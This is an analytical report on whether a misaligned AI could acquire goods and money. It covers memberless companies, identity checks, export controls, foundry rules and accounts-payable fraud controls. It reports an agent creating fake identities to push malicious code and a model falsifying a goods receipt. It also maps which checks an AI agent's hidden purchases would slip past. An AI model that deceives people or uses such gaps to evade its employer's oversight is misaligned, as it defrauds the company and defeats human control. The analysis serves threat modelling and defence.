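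Matthew Scherer, the critic Bayern answers at most length, argues that an LLC without members is no longer an LLC, and that courts would find the arrangement absurd. Bayern replies that some statutes already provide for companies without members, and Virginia lets an LLC start with none. A uniform act that many states have drawn on dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members, but Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change. Even a dissolved company can spend years winding up its affairs, during which it can still sue and sell property.

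Even if courts rejected memberless companies, Bayern thinks founders could get much the same result in other ways. Two LLCs could own each other, or a company could have 1,000 members who are strangers to one another and require 990 votes to change anything. If 20 of those members had agreed in advance to vote no, no change could pass. One cooperative state would be enough, since other states normally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of its home state. In Cambridge Blog's *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), Bayern says new laws in Vermont and Wyoming come close to giving such structures a safe harbour.

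Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, objects to the consequences, writing that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting Bayern's premises. Bayern answers that lawmakers should deal with abuse when they see it, as they do with ordinary companies. That is reasonable for Bayern's example of a robot that buys a house, but weak if the abuse would be a takeover.

Bayern may well be right about the statutes, but his argument would give an AI only the first item in the table. A human founder has to sign the papers, and the bank will still ask who runs the company. Government Technology reports that Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, thinks an AI agent probably couldn't form an LLC there because of the "human touches" in the state's procedures.

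Patibanda-Sanchez nevertheless wants to let AI agents run companies openly. John Nay's company, Norm Ai, is Delaware's partner in the project. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) recall Nay's earlier claim that the law in several states does not clearly prevent an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. Delaware's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, at first only in a supervised trial.

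An AI agent would manage the AIC and keep a signed record of everything it did. The AIC would have exactly one member, who would have to provide enough capital. It would dissolve if it lost that member, so Bayern's fourth step would dissolve it. The member could be another Delaware company, but the AIC would always need a named individual whom officials and creditors could contact. The member would normally not be liable for the AIC's debts, but could become liable by letting it do business outside its stated purpose, so the owner of an AI-run florist would have a reason to ask why it was buying machine tools.

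The bill would also require the company's name to include "AIC" or a similar label. Suppliers would benefit from knowing what kind of company they were dealing with, but an AIC would be a poor choice for an AI that wanted to go unnoticed.

### Tests of AI agents

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested some of the skills involved. Its RepliBench tasks cover what an AI would need to do to copy itself onto other computers, including passing "know your customer" checks for financial services and buying computing power. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on a set of 11 tasks, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves and staying in place afterwards.

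The 11 tasks cover much more than identity checks, so these figures don't measure how often banks would accept an AI. The tasks were also simplified, and the institute thought the models of the time were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shows a similar pattern for two even older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which were good at obtaining computing power and uneven at other tasks. Today's models are much more capable and would probably score well above 60%, but a higher score on simplified tasks would still be weak evidence that an account could survive months of monitoring.

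Some newer evidence comes from outside simulations. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) quotes the institute's account of an agent that created fake online identities during a cybersecurity test, though nobody had told it to deceive people. It used them to press the maintainer of a software project to accept its malicious code. But inventing people on a website is far easier than opening a bank account for them, and Claude Mythos 5 couldn't even get the phone number it needed for one email account.

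### Naming the person behind an agent

Several proposals would have AI agents carry their own identification. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) distinguish "thin" identity, which ties an AI's action to a human, from "thick" identity, which separates one AI agent from another. Thick identity is hard to establish because an agent can copy itself, split up or disappear. They propose a company that AIs run and identifiable humans own. The law would recognise its contracts and payments only if they carried the company's digital certificate, so a supplier could trace any valid order to the owners.

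Other proposals don't require a new type of company. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) calls for "Know Your Agent" checks, in which a firm would find out who operates an agent, which legal person is responsible for it, what it may spend and how to withdraw its authority. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends credentials that expire and that an agent can't transfer to another agent. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a Chinese system that verifies a person once and then links each of that person's agents to them. The system's design also accounts for privacy, since a small business may not want to reveal its owner's legal identity to every website its agent visits.

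These schemes are at an early stage. *AI Identity*, an April 2026 review, found no US federal law on the subject and no technical standard covering the whole chain of delegation from a person to an agent and its sub-agents. It also notes that a credential can establish an agent's identity but doesn't guarantee its behavior.

Identity checks are harder to apply to an AI that conceals that it is an AI. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that a business approached by a customer's agent often can't tell whether the customer authorised it, and proposes that businesses deal only with registered agents. But an agent can email a foundry and sign as a purchasing clerk. To exclude such agents, the foundry would have to demand proof of identity from human clerks too, which few foundries will want to do.

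### Buying under an employer's name

An AI agent at an established company can skip nearly all of these checks. When the pump company hands its purchasing to an agent, it already has a bank account, a credit limit at the casting supplier and a loading dock. Its bank may have checked the owners twenty years ago. Nobody repeats the checks when software starts writing the orders, and a payment of $29,750 to a familiar foundry matches the activity the bank expects. An agent credential would also be valid, because the company did authorise the agent.

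Bayern mentions in a footnote that an algorithm can direct some of an existing company's activities without controlling the whole company. This arrangement does not depend on a disputed reading of LLC law, and it is already common. The UK AI Security Institute examined over 1,000 public software connectors that link AI models to financial tools, and found that a growing share of new ones let agents carry out transactions between December 2024 and July 2025.

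The inherited identity works best for the company's usual business. A new supplier may want a credit application, and a DNA company would wonder why a pump maker was placing an order. If something went wrong, investigators would quickly find the company's directors, who might know nothing about it. The prospect of being found would deter an AI less than a human fraudster, but it gives the directors a reason to supervise their agent.

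They could also give the agent a separate account with a narrow purpose. A manufacturer's bank might see nothing odd in a $300,000 payment to a server dealer, but the same payment would stand out in an account used only to buy seals.

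## Customer screening at manufacturers and export-control red flags

When a company's own AI agent places an order, the bank has no new customer to check, so the manufacturer may be the only outsider able to ask what the goods are for. Manufacturers mostly ask about price, payment and whether they can make the part. Export control, which restricts what companies can send abroad, where, and to whom, is the main law that makes them ask anything else.

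### Two hundred housings for Chile

Suppose the casting supplier gets an order for 200 pump housings from a new customer in Chile. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of most commercial goods. The website of BIS (2026) takes exporters through a series of licensing steps. For this order, the answers might be:

| Step | Answer for this order | What would change the answer |
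|---|---|---|
| Classify the goods | Ordinary cast iron, on no control list | An alloy that resists corrosive chemicals |
| Check the destination | Chile, no licence needed | A country under embargo, such as Iran |
| Check the end user | No match on government lists | A listed buyer or recipient |
| Check the end use | Irrigation pumps | A chemical weapons plant |
| Resolve red flags | None | A final delivery address at a freight company |

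Classification depends on more than the shape of a part. The control list includes some pumps and pump casings made of corrosion-resistant materials, because a chemical weapons programme could use them. A housing for one of these pumps might look just like one for a water pump. Goods that the regulations cover but the list doesn't mention fall into a class called EAR99, which includes most ordinary products. EAR99 goods can go to most countries without a licence.

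The supplier's software checks the end user by comparing the names in the order with several government lists. The best known is the Entity List, which names foreign companies and organisations that need a licence to receive specified US goods. For many of them, the licence requirement applies to everything the regulations cover, including a plain iron casting.

The end-use step also covers unlisted goods. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its castings will help to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or certain missiles, and for some countries the rules also cover military uses. If the supplier finds a problem at any step, it can refuse the order or apply to BIS for a licence and wait for a decision.

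### What a seller is supposed to know

Under the US regulations, "knowledge" includes both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer this awareness if a seller consciously disregarded the facts or deliberately avoided learning them, which lawyers call wilful blindness. A sales manager who tells staff not to ask where the castings are going can't use the resulting ignorance as a defence.

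But BIS's guidance also lets an exporter accept what the customer says without investigating it, if there are no red flags and no specific rule requires more. A seller can therefore meet its duty by accepting a believable lie about the end use, although the buyer who told the lie has probably broken the law.

Ignorance is a weaker defence when the buyer or the goods are on an export-control list. BIS can impose a civil penalty on a company that ships listed goods without the required licence, even by honest mistake.

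It is less clear what an on-demand manufacturer "knows" when its software accepts an order and nobody reads the customer's messages. The company still holds the information, so leaving it unread might count as deliberate avoidance, though a workshop that never asked about end use has little such information to ignore.

### A bakery that wants lasers

BIS publishes a list of red flags with its guidance. In one example, a small bakery orders several sophisticated lasers. Others include a customer who:

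- is reluctant to say what the product is for;
- has little or no business background;
- doesn't know how the product performs but wants it anyway;
- offers cash for an expensive item that buyers normally finance;
- turns down routine installation, training or maintenance;
- gives a freight forwarder as the final destination.

The seller can still go ahead with the sale after a red flag if it finds a satisfactory explanation, such as the bakery having started a business engraving cake tins.

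An AI agent could easily avoid some of these flags, because it would know the product's specifications and could explain an end use in as much detail as the seller wanted. It would have more trouble with flags that depend on facts outside the conversation, such as the company's history and line of business. Installation would also be a problem, because the technician who sets up the machine will see the room it is going into.

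BIS has also added red flags for particular industries. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes flags added in October 2023 to help foundries recognise restricted chip designs. TSMC was making dies for Sophgo around that time, so the flags either came too late or did not work.

### Companies owned by listed companies

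A listed company can get past a name check by setting up a new company with a different name. BIS tried to address this in September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule, which restricts any company if listed companies' combined ownership of it is at least 50%. For example, a buyer owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another is restricted because the total is 55%.

The rule also applies down a chain of companies. Suppose a listed company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 50% of the buyer. A US bank looking for beneficial owners would multiply the shares and get 30%. Under the Affiliates Rule, the holding company is restricted, so its whole 50% counts and the buyer is restricted too.

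The rule added another red flag. According to International Trade Insights (2025), an exporter that knows a buyer has a listed owner, but can't find out how much of the buyer that owner holds, must get a licence. The exporter and buyer therefore bear the burden of an unclear ownership structure, whereas normally the exporter could accept the buyer's explanation.

BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. While the rule is suspended, the list-based restrictions apply only to listed companies and to parts of them that aren't legally distinct, such as branches, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). A separately incorporated subsidiary can therefore buy goods that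 its parent can't, provided the goods aren't really for the parent and no other control applies.

Even if the rule were in force, it would help only when a listed party owns the buyer. No government list includes a misaligned AI, and a front company it set up with a recruited helper would have no listed owner.

### Goods on no list

When Walter Somers asked about Iraq's steel tubes in 1988, the British trade department advised that they didn't need a licence. Governments have since adopted catch-all controls, which let them require a licence for goods that aren't on any list. The US end-use rule above is one of these. The EU and UK versions differ mainly in how much the exporter has to suspect:

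| | Main uses covered | What triggers the control |
|---|---|---|
| US | Weapons of mass destruction, certain missiles, military uses in some countries | The government informs the exporter, or the exporter knows or has reason to know |
| EU | Weapons of mass destruction, military uses in countries under an arms embargo | The authorities inform the exporter, or the exporter is aware; member states can add suspicion |
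| UK | Much the same as the EU | For weapons of mass destruction, the government informs the exporter, or the exporter is aware or has grounds for suspicion |

In the EU, an exporter that is aware of a prohibited use must notify its national authority, which decides whether the goods need a licence. A British exporter with grounds for suspicion can still ship if it makes all reasonable enquiries and is satisfied with the answers. In practice, this is similar to how exporters resolve a red flag in the US.

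Under today's rules, Walter Somers's doubts might have stopped the tubes, because officials could act even if the tubes were not on a control list. But the control still depends on someone being suspicious, and nothing would trigger it if the forge believed the petrochemical story and no intelligence agency had warned the government.

### Prohibited parts and controlled drawings

On-demand manufacturers apply these rules to thousands of small orders, often without speaking to the customer. Their published terms commonly exclude weapons and illegal items. For example, SendCutSend, a US company that cuts sheet metal to order, refuses certain firearm parts. The customer must normally say whether a drawing is subject to export controls, since a workshop can't reliably tell from the geometry.

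Drawings of military parts come under stricter US rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Only "US persons" (citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum) can see them without authorisation. Showing one to a foreign employee counts as an export even if the drawing never leaves the factory. Xometry can restrict such jobs to US workshops registered with the State Department. This limits how many people see the drawing but doesn't reveal what the customer plans to do with the part.

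The best-known penalty in this industry involved Quickparts, an on-demand manufacturer owned by the 3D-printing company 3D Systems. According to the US government, Quickparts emailed customers' controlled drawings, including designs for aerospace and military electronics, to China for several years to get price quotes. In February 2023, 3D Systems agreed to pay $20 million to settle with the State Department, about $2.8 million to BIS, and up to $4.5 million to the Justice Department, which was investigating the company's work on government contracts. The State Department let the company spend half of the $20 million on improving compliance.

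The government penalised Quickparts, a manufacturer, for sending its customers' drawings to unauthorised recipients. The customers had done nothing wrong, so companies that learned from the case would guard drawings more carefully but would have no new reason to ask customers what their parts were for.

### Files for printed guns

Some US states have gone further for guns and regulated the design files themselves. New Jersey made it a crime in 2018 to distribute files for printing guns to people who aren't registered or licensed manufacturers. In 2025, California widened the liability of people who distribute these files. In January 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed requiring 3D printer manufacturers to include software that blocks the printing of guns and gun parts. California legislators introduced a similar bill the next month.

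Software that screens for gun parts compares a shape with a library of known parts, much as a DNA supplier compares an order with sequences of concern. But many gun parts are simple tubes, pins and blocks, so a strict filter would also stop people from printing plumbing fittings, while a loose one would miss some gun parts.

False alarms are a problem even with a fairly accurate filter. Suppose an on-demand manufacturer receives 100,000 files, of which 10 are gun parts, and its software catches 90% of gun parts and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. The software would flag 9 gun parts and about 1,000 other files, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. A reviewer spending five minutes on each flagged file would need about 84 hours to check them all.

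A library also works only for shapes that somebody has already identified as dangerous. It could help stop an AI from ordering copies of a known weapon, but not from ordering an unfamiliar machine that it had designed itself.

### Chips that foundries must presume restricted

For chip foundries, US regulators have reversed the usual assumption that the customer is telling the truth. BIS issued its Foundry Due Diligence Rule in January 2025, after TSMC made dies that ended up in Huawei's processors. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that foundries had struggled to detect customers' false statements about how powerful their designs were.

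The rule applies to logic chips made with advanced processes, broadly those called 16 nanometres or below. A foundry must presume that such a chip is a restricted AI processor for data centres, whatever the designer says. The law firm WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) sets out the ways to overcome the presumption:

- A designer with "approved" or "authorized" status attests that the chip is below the performance limit.
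- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo (including China), and verifies the number of transistors.
- An approved packaging company does the packaging and verifies the number.

The transistor count is a rough measure of what a chip can do, and customers can't lie about it as easily as performance because someone else checks it. The basic limit is 30 billion transistors. If a French company designed a camera chip with 8 billion, a foundry in Taiwan could package it, confirm the count and ship it without a licence.

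A designer has to apply to the US government for approval. According to the law firm WSGR, a committee considers the company's compliance record, its ability to prevent misuse of computing resources, and its relationships with other companies. This review is much more like a bank's customer screening than a machine shop's. The deadline to apply is 31 December 2026, according to an April notice from BIS (2026), and applicants can then count as authorised for 180 days.

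In 2026, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China complained that an announcement had left it unclear whether the rule still required foundries to carry out the checks before shipping unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China. Sophgo had ordered dies of this kind.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, has since removed two of the three options for many designers. The Korean report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) explains that transistor counts no longer help designers based in China, Russia and other countries of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The same applies to designers whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of these countries. These designers can now use only the approved or authorised route.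 If the camera chip's designer were an unapproved Singapore company, the foundry would now need a licence to ship the chip.

According to 이, the aim is to stop Chinese companies from setting up front companies in South-East Asia and having AI chips made in pieces that each fall below the limit. Honest designers in Singapore also lose the easier options, which may seriously burden small companies without the staff to apply for approval.

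The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reports that TSMC almost immediately halted affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets a US licence. Chinese designers can generally still use its older 28- and 40-nanometre processes if the chips don't need high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC's staff must also scrutinise customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes more closely, including for orders placed through subsidiaries or intermediaries in Europe or the US.

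An AI trying to get its own advanced chip made would now find it hard to pose as an unknown start-up, at least from the affected countries. It would have a better chance working inside a designer on the government's approved list, which includes Nvidia, AMD and Apple. Any of these companies could unknowingly attest to a design that its own AI agent had altered, and the foundry would be relying on the company's engineers to catch the change.

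Under the November rule, an exporter also needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre providing large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, which are rated at about 15,800 each. The rule can also require a licence if a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips are delivered.

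This is unusual because most export checks end when the goods arrive at the stated address. Under a similar rule from January (Federal Register, 2026), some licences to send advanced chips to China require the recipient to screen its remote users. Both rules would make data centres ask more about who is using their computers. But the November rule depends on where a customer has its headquarters, so an AI working inside a US company would pass that test.

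### How violations come to light

Even a careful exporter can make mistakes with these rules. Between September 2020 and September 2024, the German engineering company Bosch sent Huawei and its affiliates about $72 million in software and motion and other small sensors. Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026) reports that Bosch had no US licence for the shipments. Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019, so checking the customer's name would have produced a match. But US rules also cover some foreign-made goods that depend on US technology, and Bosch may have gone wrong at the first step, by not recognising that the rules applied to its sensors.

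The penalty was half the value of the goods, and it would probably have been higher if Bosch had not reported itself and cooperated. The shipments had gone on for four years and were sent to one of the most closely watched companies in the world under that company's own name.

Smugglers of AI chips are more likely to hide the customer. According to the US Justice Department, a Texas company called Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The paperwork misdescribed the goods and the recipients, so officials and carriers who saw only the paperwork could not have learned from it that the chips were on the control list.

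*Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (Public Trust Tracker, 2026) describes a larger, unresolved inquiry. Commerce investigators began examining Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, in 2024 because they suspected it of routing Nvidia chips to China. The case later moved to the Justice Department. By 1 December 2026, no charges were public and neither the Justice Department nor the FBI had confirmed an investigation. Members of Congress have also been questioning Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about export controls among other matters, according to Betz's *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (2026).

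Like the known frauds, these cases don't show how often screening fails, because refused orders rarely make the news. Undercover tests avoid part of this problem, since the investigators know which of their own attempts failed.

### Undercover purchases

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has tested several times whether buyers with no genuine need could obtain sensitive goods.

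| Year of report | What investigators sought | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Licences to buy radioactive sources | One of two applications succeeded |
| 2009 | Military and dual-use equipment | A dozen items bought |
| 2016 | Licences to buy radioactive sources | One of three attempts succeeded |
| 2022 | Radioactive material | Both purchases succeeded |

The 2009 test is the closest to the ordering claim. GAO bought night-vision scopes and electronic parts with uses in missiles and nuclear weapons, all from sellers in the US. It then mailed harmless dummies of some of them abroad, and nobody stopped the packages. GAO found that the law placed few restrictions on selling these items within the country. The sellers had mostly followed the law, which required them to ask domestic buyers very little.

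Radioactive material is different because buyers in the US need a licence for it. In 2007, the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, granted a licence to GAO's investigators. Maryland told them its staff would visit first, and they withdrew their application. The commission then told its reviewers to meet or visit unfamiliar applicants before granting a licence. That probably helped, but one of three attempts still succeeded in GAO's next test.

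In 2022, GAO's investigators paid two suppliers for the material. Both suppliers shipped it, and the investigators refused delivery for safety reasons. GAO recommended that suppliers confirm every licence of this type directly with the regulator and that the commission make its licences harder to forge. The commission was already working on stricter rules.

GAO's investigators were professionals, and their seven attempts to get radioactive material are far too few to estimate a success rate. Everyone involved also knew the material was dangerous, so an order for ordinary parts such as brackets would presumably have gone through more easily. The most effective check was a site visit, which an AI could pass only if it had real premises and a person there to meet the visitor.

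### A domestic order for ordinary parts

Export controls apply to listed goods, risky destinations and listed customers, and otherwise to end uses that someone already knows about or suspects. If the casting supplier's customer is in Ohio instead of Chile, the housings aren't leaving the country and the supplier can skip nearly everything in the table. It has no general duty to ask what a pump is for, though sanctions forbid it to deal with certain people even at home, and it must not sell to someone it knows is planning an illegal export.

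This is also true of some very powerful goods. A US company that runs data centres can buy the latest AI chips domestically without an export licence. If its purchasing agent secretly adds a few extra chips to an order, the company is still their legal end user, even if the agent plans to use them for its own purposes.

Separate laws cover domestic sales of particular dangerous goods, such as explosives, some chemicals and radioactive sources, and the new policy on synthetic DNA will add another check for researchers with federal funding. All of these rules also start from a list, and an AI would find listed items much harder to buy than motors, castings and computers.

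Governments could in principle extend end-use questions to every industrial order. For a machine shop with 5,000 orders a year, spending 15 minutes on each would take 1,250 hours, more than half of one employee's time. Most answers would describe ordinary uses, such as a bracket for a conveyor, and the shop couldn't check them. Asking only about unusual customers or unusually large orders of computers and robots would take less time, and the seller might learn more. But the seller would question an agent that had been a good customer for years only if it placed a strange enough order.

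## Invoice matching and payment fraud detection

Before a company pays for goods, its accounts department checks the invoice, whether or not the supplier questioned the order. The department has a strong reason to look for errors, because the company loses money on those it misses. But most of its checks concern the payment, and few test whether anyone needed the goods.

### A match with numbers

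The three-way match at the pump company caught four cracked housings. Companies seldom require the figures to agree exactly, since metal surcharges and rounding often change a price slightly between order and invoice. Instead, they set a tolerance, which is the largest difference the software will accept. In Microsoft's *About Accounts payable invoice matching*, the tolerance is 5%, so if batteries are ordered at 1.00 each, an invoice at 1.05 passes and one at 1.10 doesn't.

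Suppose the pump company also allows 5%, and no more than $1,000 in total on any order. Two invoices arrive:

| | Housings | Seals |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | 350 at $85.00 | 400 at $6.00 |
| Goods received | 350 | 0 |
| Invoice | 350 at $86.70 | 400 at $6.00 |
| Price difference | 2%, or $595 | None |
| Quantity difference | None | 400 |
| Result | Passes | Held |

The casting supplier has added a surcharge of $1.70 to the $85.00 price of each housing. This is an increase of 2%, or $595 for all 350 housings. Both figures are within the limits, so the company pays the surcharge and probably nobody looks at it.

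The price on the seal invoice is correct, but the warehouse has no record of a delivery. The seals may be lost, or on a pallet that nobody has booked in yet. According to Microsoft's *Use workflow and product match receipts*, the software can retry the match at intervals, and it stops after a number of attempts that the company sets.

Small differences can add up over several invoices, so the software can also check the running total. In another of Microsoft's examples, a company orders 1,000 USB drives for $10,000 and receives three invoices, each with a unit price 8% too high. The first two pass because the tolerance is 10%. The third brings the total to $11,880, which exceeds the order by $1,880, more than the $500 allowed.

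### From invoice to bank statement

A supplier that hasn't been paid may send the same invoice again, so the software also looks for duplicates. SAP's *Change Duplicate Invoice Check From AND to OR Condition For Supplier Invoices* describes a check that compares chosen details, such as the supplier, date, amount and invoice number, and gives a warning only if they all match. This check is better at catching honest repeats than deliberate fraud. SAP also tells companies to plan extra controls for some invoices that the standard check doesn't cover.

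Changed bank details are a bigger danger. In business email compromise, criminals use a hijacked or imitation email account to get a company to send them money. The impostors who obtained milk powder on credit used a version of this to get goods instead. The FBI (2020) described a false invoice that was nearly identical to the supplier's previous one, except for an email address and phone numbers. Companies are therefore supposed to confirm new bank details by calling a number they already have on file.

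The US Association for Financial Professionals (AFP, 2026) surveyed 465 people who manage companies' cash and payments. Of these, 94% said their organisations confirmed transfer requests by calling a number from official records, and 63% rated this very effective. However, one respondent's accounts staff called the number in the fraudster's email. The company avoided a loss only because its system failed to save the new payment details and the fraudster's account couldn't accept the payment that followed.

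Next, someone has to approve the payment. Typically one employee prepares a batch of matched invoices, another releases the money, and a senior manager also signs for large amounts. The approver sees suppliers and totals, and usually has to trust that the earlier checks worked. In another case in the AFP survey, a criminal took over a real supplier's mailbox and sent false invoices, which passed every approval step.

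The last check is bank reconciliation, in which staff compare the bank statement with the company's record of payments. It catches payments the company never meant to make. A bank can do part of this in advance by comparing each cheque with a list of those the company issued. AFP's *The 2026 Payments Fraud Outlook* (2026) reports that several companies blocked false cheques this way, some for more than $100,000. It also describes a company that paid $150,000 after a false request from a trusted supplier and recovered $915.

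### Rules, digits and anomaly models

These checks examine one invoice or payment at a time. Auditors and some companies also search the whole ledger for odd patterns. The simplest method is a list of rules that flag, for example, payments made at weekends, invoices just below an approval limit, or suppliers that share a bank account with an employee.

Annual audits must include rule-based tests of journal entries, the individual records that make up a ledger. Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues (2026) write in *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data* that these tests often produce long lists that take auditors a lot of extra work to review. They are trying to shorten the lists by combining the rules with machine learning.

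Another test uses Benford's law, which gives the expected share of amounts that start with each digit d:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30% of invoice amounts should start with 1 and 4.6% with 9. The law holds roughly for amounts that range from a few dollars to many thousands. Out of 1,000 invoices, about 46 should start with 9, and chance alone would seldom push the number above 60. If 90 do, somebody may be keeping purchases just under a $10,000 approval limit, as Jamie Petrone did at Yale. There may also be a harmless explanation, such as a $95 part that the company buys every week. The test can't find a single unneeded order for $29,750, because that adds only one more amount starting with 2.

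Anomaly models check combinations of details. One common type, the autoencoder, learns to compress each entry into a few numbers and then rebuild it. It rebuilds familiar entries more accurately than unusual ones, so a large error marks an entry for review. A foundry's invoice charged to pump production would produce a small error, while a server dealer's invoice charged to building maintenance would probably produce a large one.

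Suppose a ledger has 300,000 entries, 100 of them fraudulent, and a model flags 500 entries, including all 100 fraudulent ones. Four out of five flags are false alarms, but an auditor has to read only about 0.17% of the ledger. If the model had to flag 1,100 entries to find the same 100, there would be ten false alarms for every fraudulent entry.

Detection rates for real fraud are hard to measure because companies rarely publish their ledgers and nobody knows every fraud in a real one. Researchers therefore depend heavily on artificial anomalies. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (2026), which compares detectors when auditors have time to read only a limited number of entries, describes a public test ledger with eight kinds of marked anomaly, six of which researchers had inserted. Tests with artificial anomalies measure how well a model finds the kinds that researchers chose to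 insert.

In *ERP-RiskBench*, Mishra (2026) trained models on a mixture of public purchasing records, labelled fraud data and artificial ERP data. Discrepancies in the three-way match were among the most useful signs of risk, though this may partly be because Mishra used rules to insert the risky cases into the artificial data. If the finding holds in real companies, unneeded orders may be hard to detect, because they needn't produce any discrepancy.

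### How much gets through, and for how long

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 complaints of business email compromise, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. Losses in 2024 were $2.77 billion.

Reporting payment fraud quickly can save much of the money. In 2025, the FBI tried to stop transfers in 3,900 fraud incidents of various kinds, and banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion involved. In one case, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a criminal's account. The FBI had arranged a freeze on that account a month earlier because of another victim, so the receiving bank questioned the transfer and the sending bank recalled it.

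Fraud by employees usually takes longer to find. For ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners collected 2,402 cases that its members had investigated in 143 countries and territories. The median loss was $104,000, and the median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. Two types are especially relevant here:

| Type of fraud | Share of cases | Median loss | Median time to detection |
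|---|---|---|---|
| Billing schemes, such as invoices from a sham supplier | 21% | $90,000 | 14 months |
| Theft of stock, equipment and other non-cash assets | 23% | $75,000 | 12 months |

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audits 15% and management reviews 13%. Automated monitoring found only 3%, and external auditors 2%. Suppliers sent about 11% of the tips, so they exposed roughly 5% of all the frauds, more than automated monitoring did.

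The 3% figure understates how much fraud the software catches. Software that blocks a false payment on the first day leaves no case for a fraud examiner to investigate, and when an alert leads to an internal audit, the detection may be credited to the audit. About half of the organisations monitored their data proactively. Frauds there lasted a median of 9 months, compared with 16 months elsewhere, but companies that pay for monitoring probably have better controls in general, so monitoring may not explain the whole difference.

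Like the court cases, ACFE's figures leave out frauds that nobody has discovered, so the true median could be longer than 12 months.

Tips might be less common if the culprit were an AI agent. ACFE found that 84% of the human fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural warning sign, such as living beyond their means. An AI agent wouldn't show signs of personal spending, so colleagues would have to notice the goods or the paperwork instead.

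### A real order for real goods

The controls between invoice and payment check whether the company received what it ordered at the agreed price and paid the right supplier. Suppose an AI agent at the pump company orders 20 electric motors that nobody needs, for $9,000 in total. The supplier is genuine, the warehouse receives and records the motors, and the invoice is correct. The order correctly passes the match, the duplicate check and the bank reconciliation because all the records are accurate.

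In the ERP simulation, one model falsified a goods receipt. An agent that wants real goods has no need to do this, and a false record would only give the company's staff more to find.

The motors could still attract attention elsewhere in the company:

- **The cost-centre owner**, the manager whose budget pays for them, may get a monthly list of charges. If maintenance normally spends between $70,000 and $90,000 a month, an extra $9,000 won't stand out in the total. The manager has to read the individual lines, and know that the department hasn't installed any motors.
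- **A review of new suppliers** would pick up the order if the agent had to add the motor dealer to the system. Someone can list every supplier added in the last three months, with the name of whoever asked for it. An existing supplier wouldn't be on that list.
- **Reports on slow-moving stock** show items that nobody has used for six months or a year. They would show the motors if they were still on the shelf. If somebody had taken them, a stock count would come up 20 short. Goods that a company treats as an immediate expense, such as small tools, usually don't appear in either.
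- **Internal auditors** can ask why the company bought something, and may pick this order as part of a sample. They are more likely to choose large or unusual ones.

External auditors are a weaker safeguard because they mainly check whether the accounts are materially wrong, meaning wrong by enough to mislead an investor or lender. A common rule of thumb sets that level at around 0.5% of revenue, or $250,000 for a company with sales of $50 million. The $9,000 spent on motors is far below that, and the accounts are correct anyway because the company really did buy them. A revised international standard on auditors' responsibilities for fraud applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, according to the reference list of *Payroll Fraud Detection in Synthetic HR/ERP Graphs* (2026). It may lead auditors to ask more questions about fraud, but a useless purchase recorded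 honestly would still not make the accounts wrong.

Most of these checks also happen after delivery. A buyer with 30 days' credit pays for housings with a six-week lead time about ten weeks after ordering them. If an unneeded order went undetected for as long as the median billing scheme, the goods would have been available for about a year before it was discovered. This comparison is rough because ACFE measures schemes that often involve many transactions, while a single order might be discovered sooner or never.

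### Whose money pays

An AI that buys through its employer has to get past all these people. One that pays with outside money, perhaps through a front company, avoids them but faces others:

| Who might notice | Employer's account pays | Outside money pays |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts department | Holds the invoice if the goods haven't arrived | Has no invoice to check |
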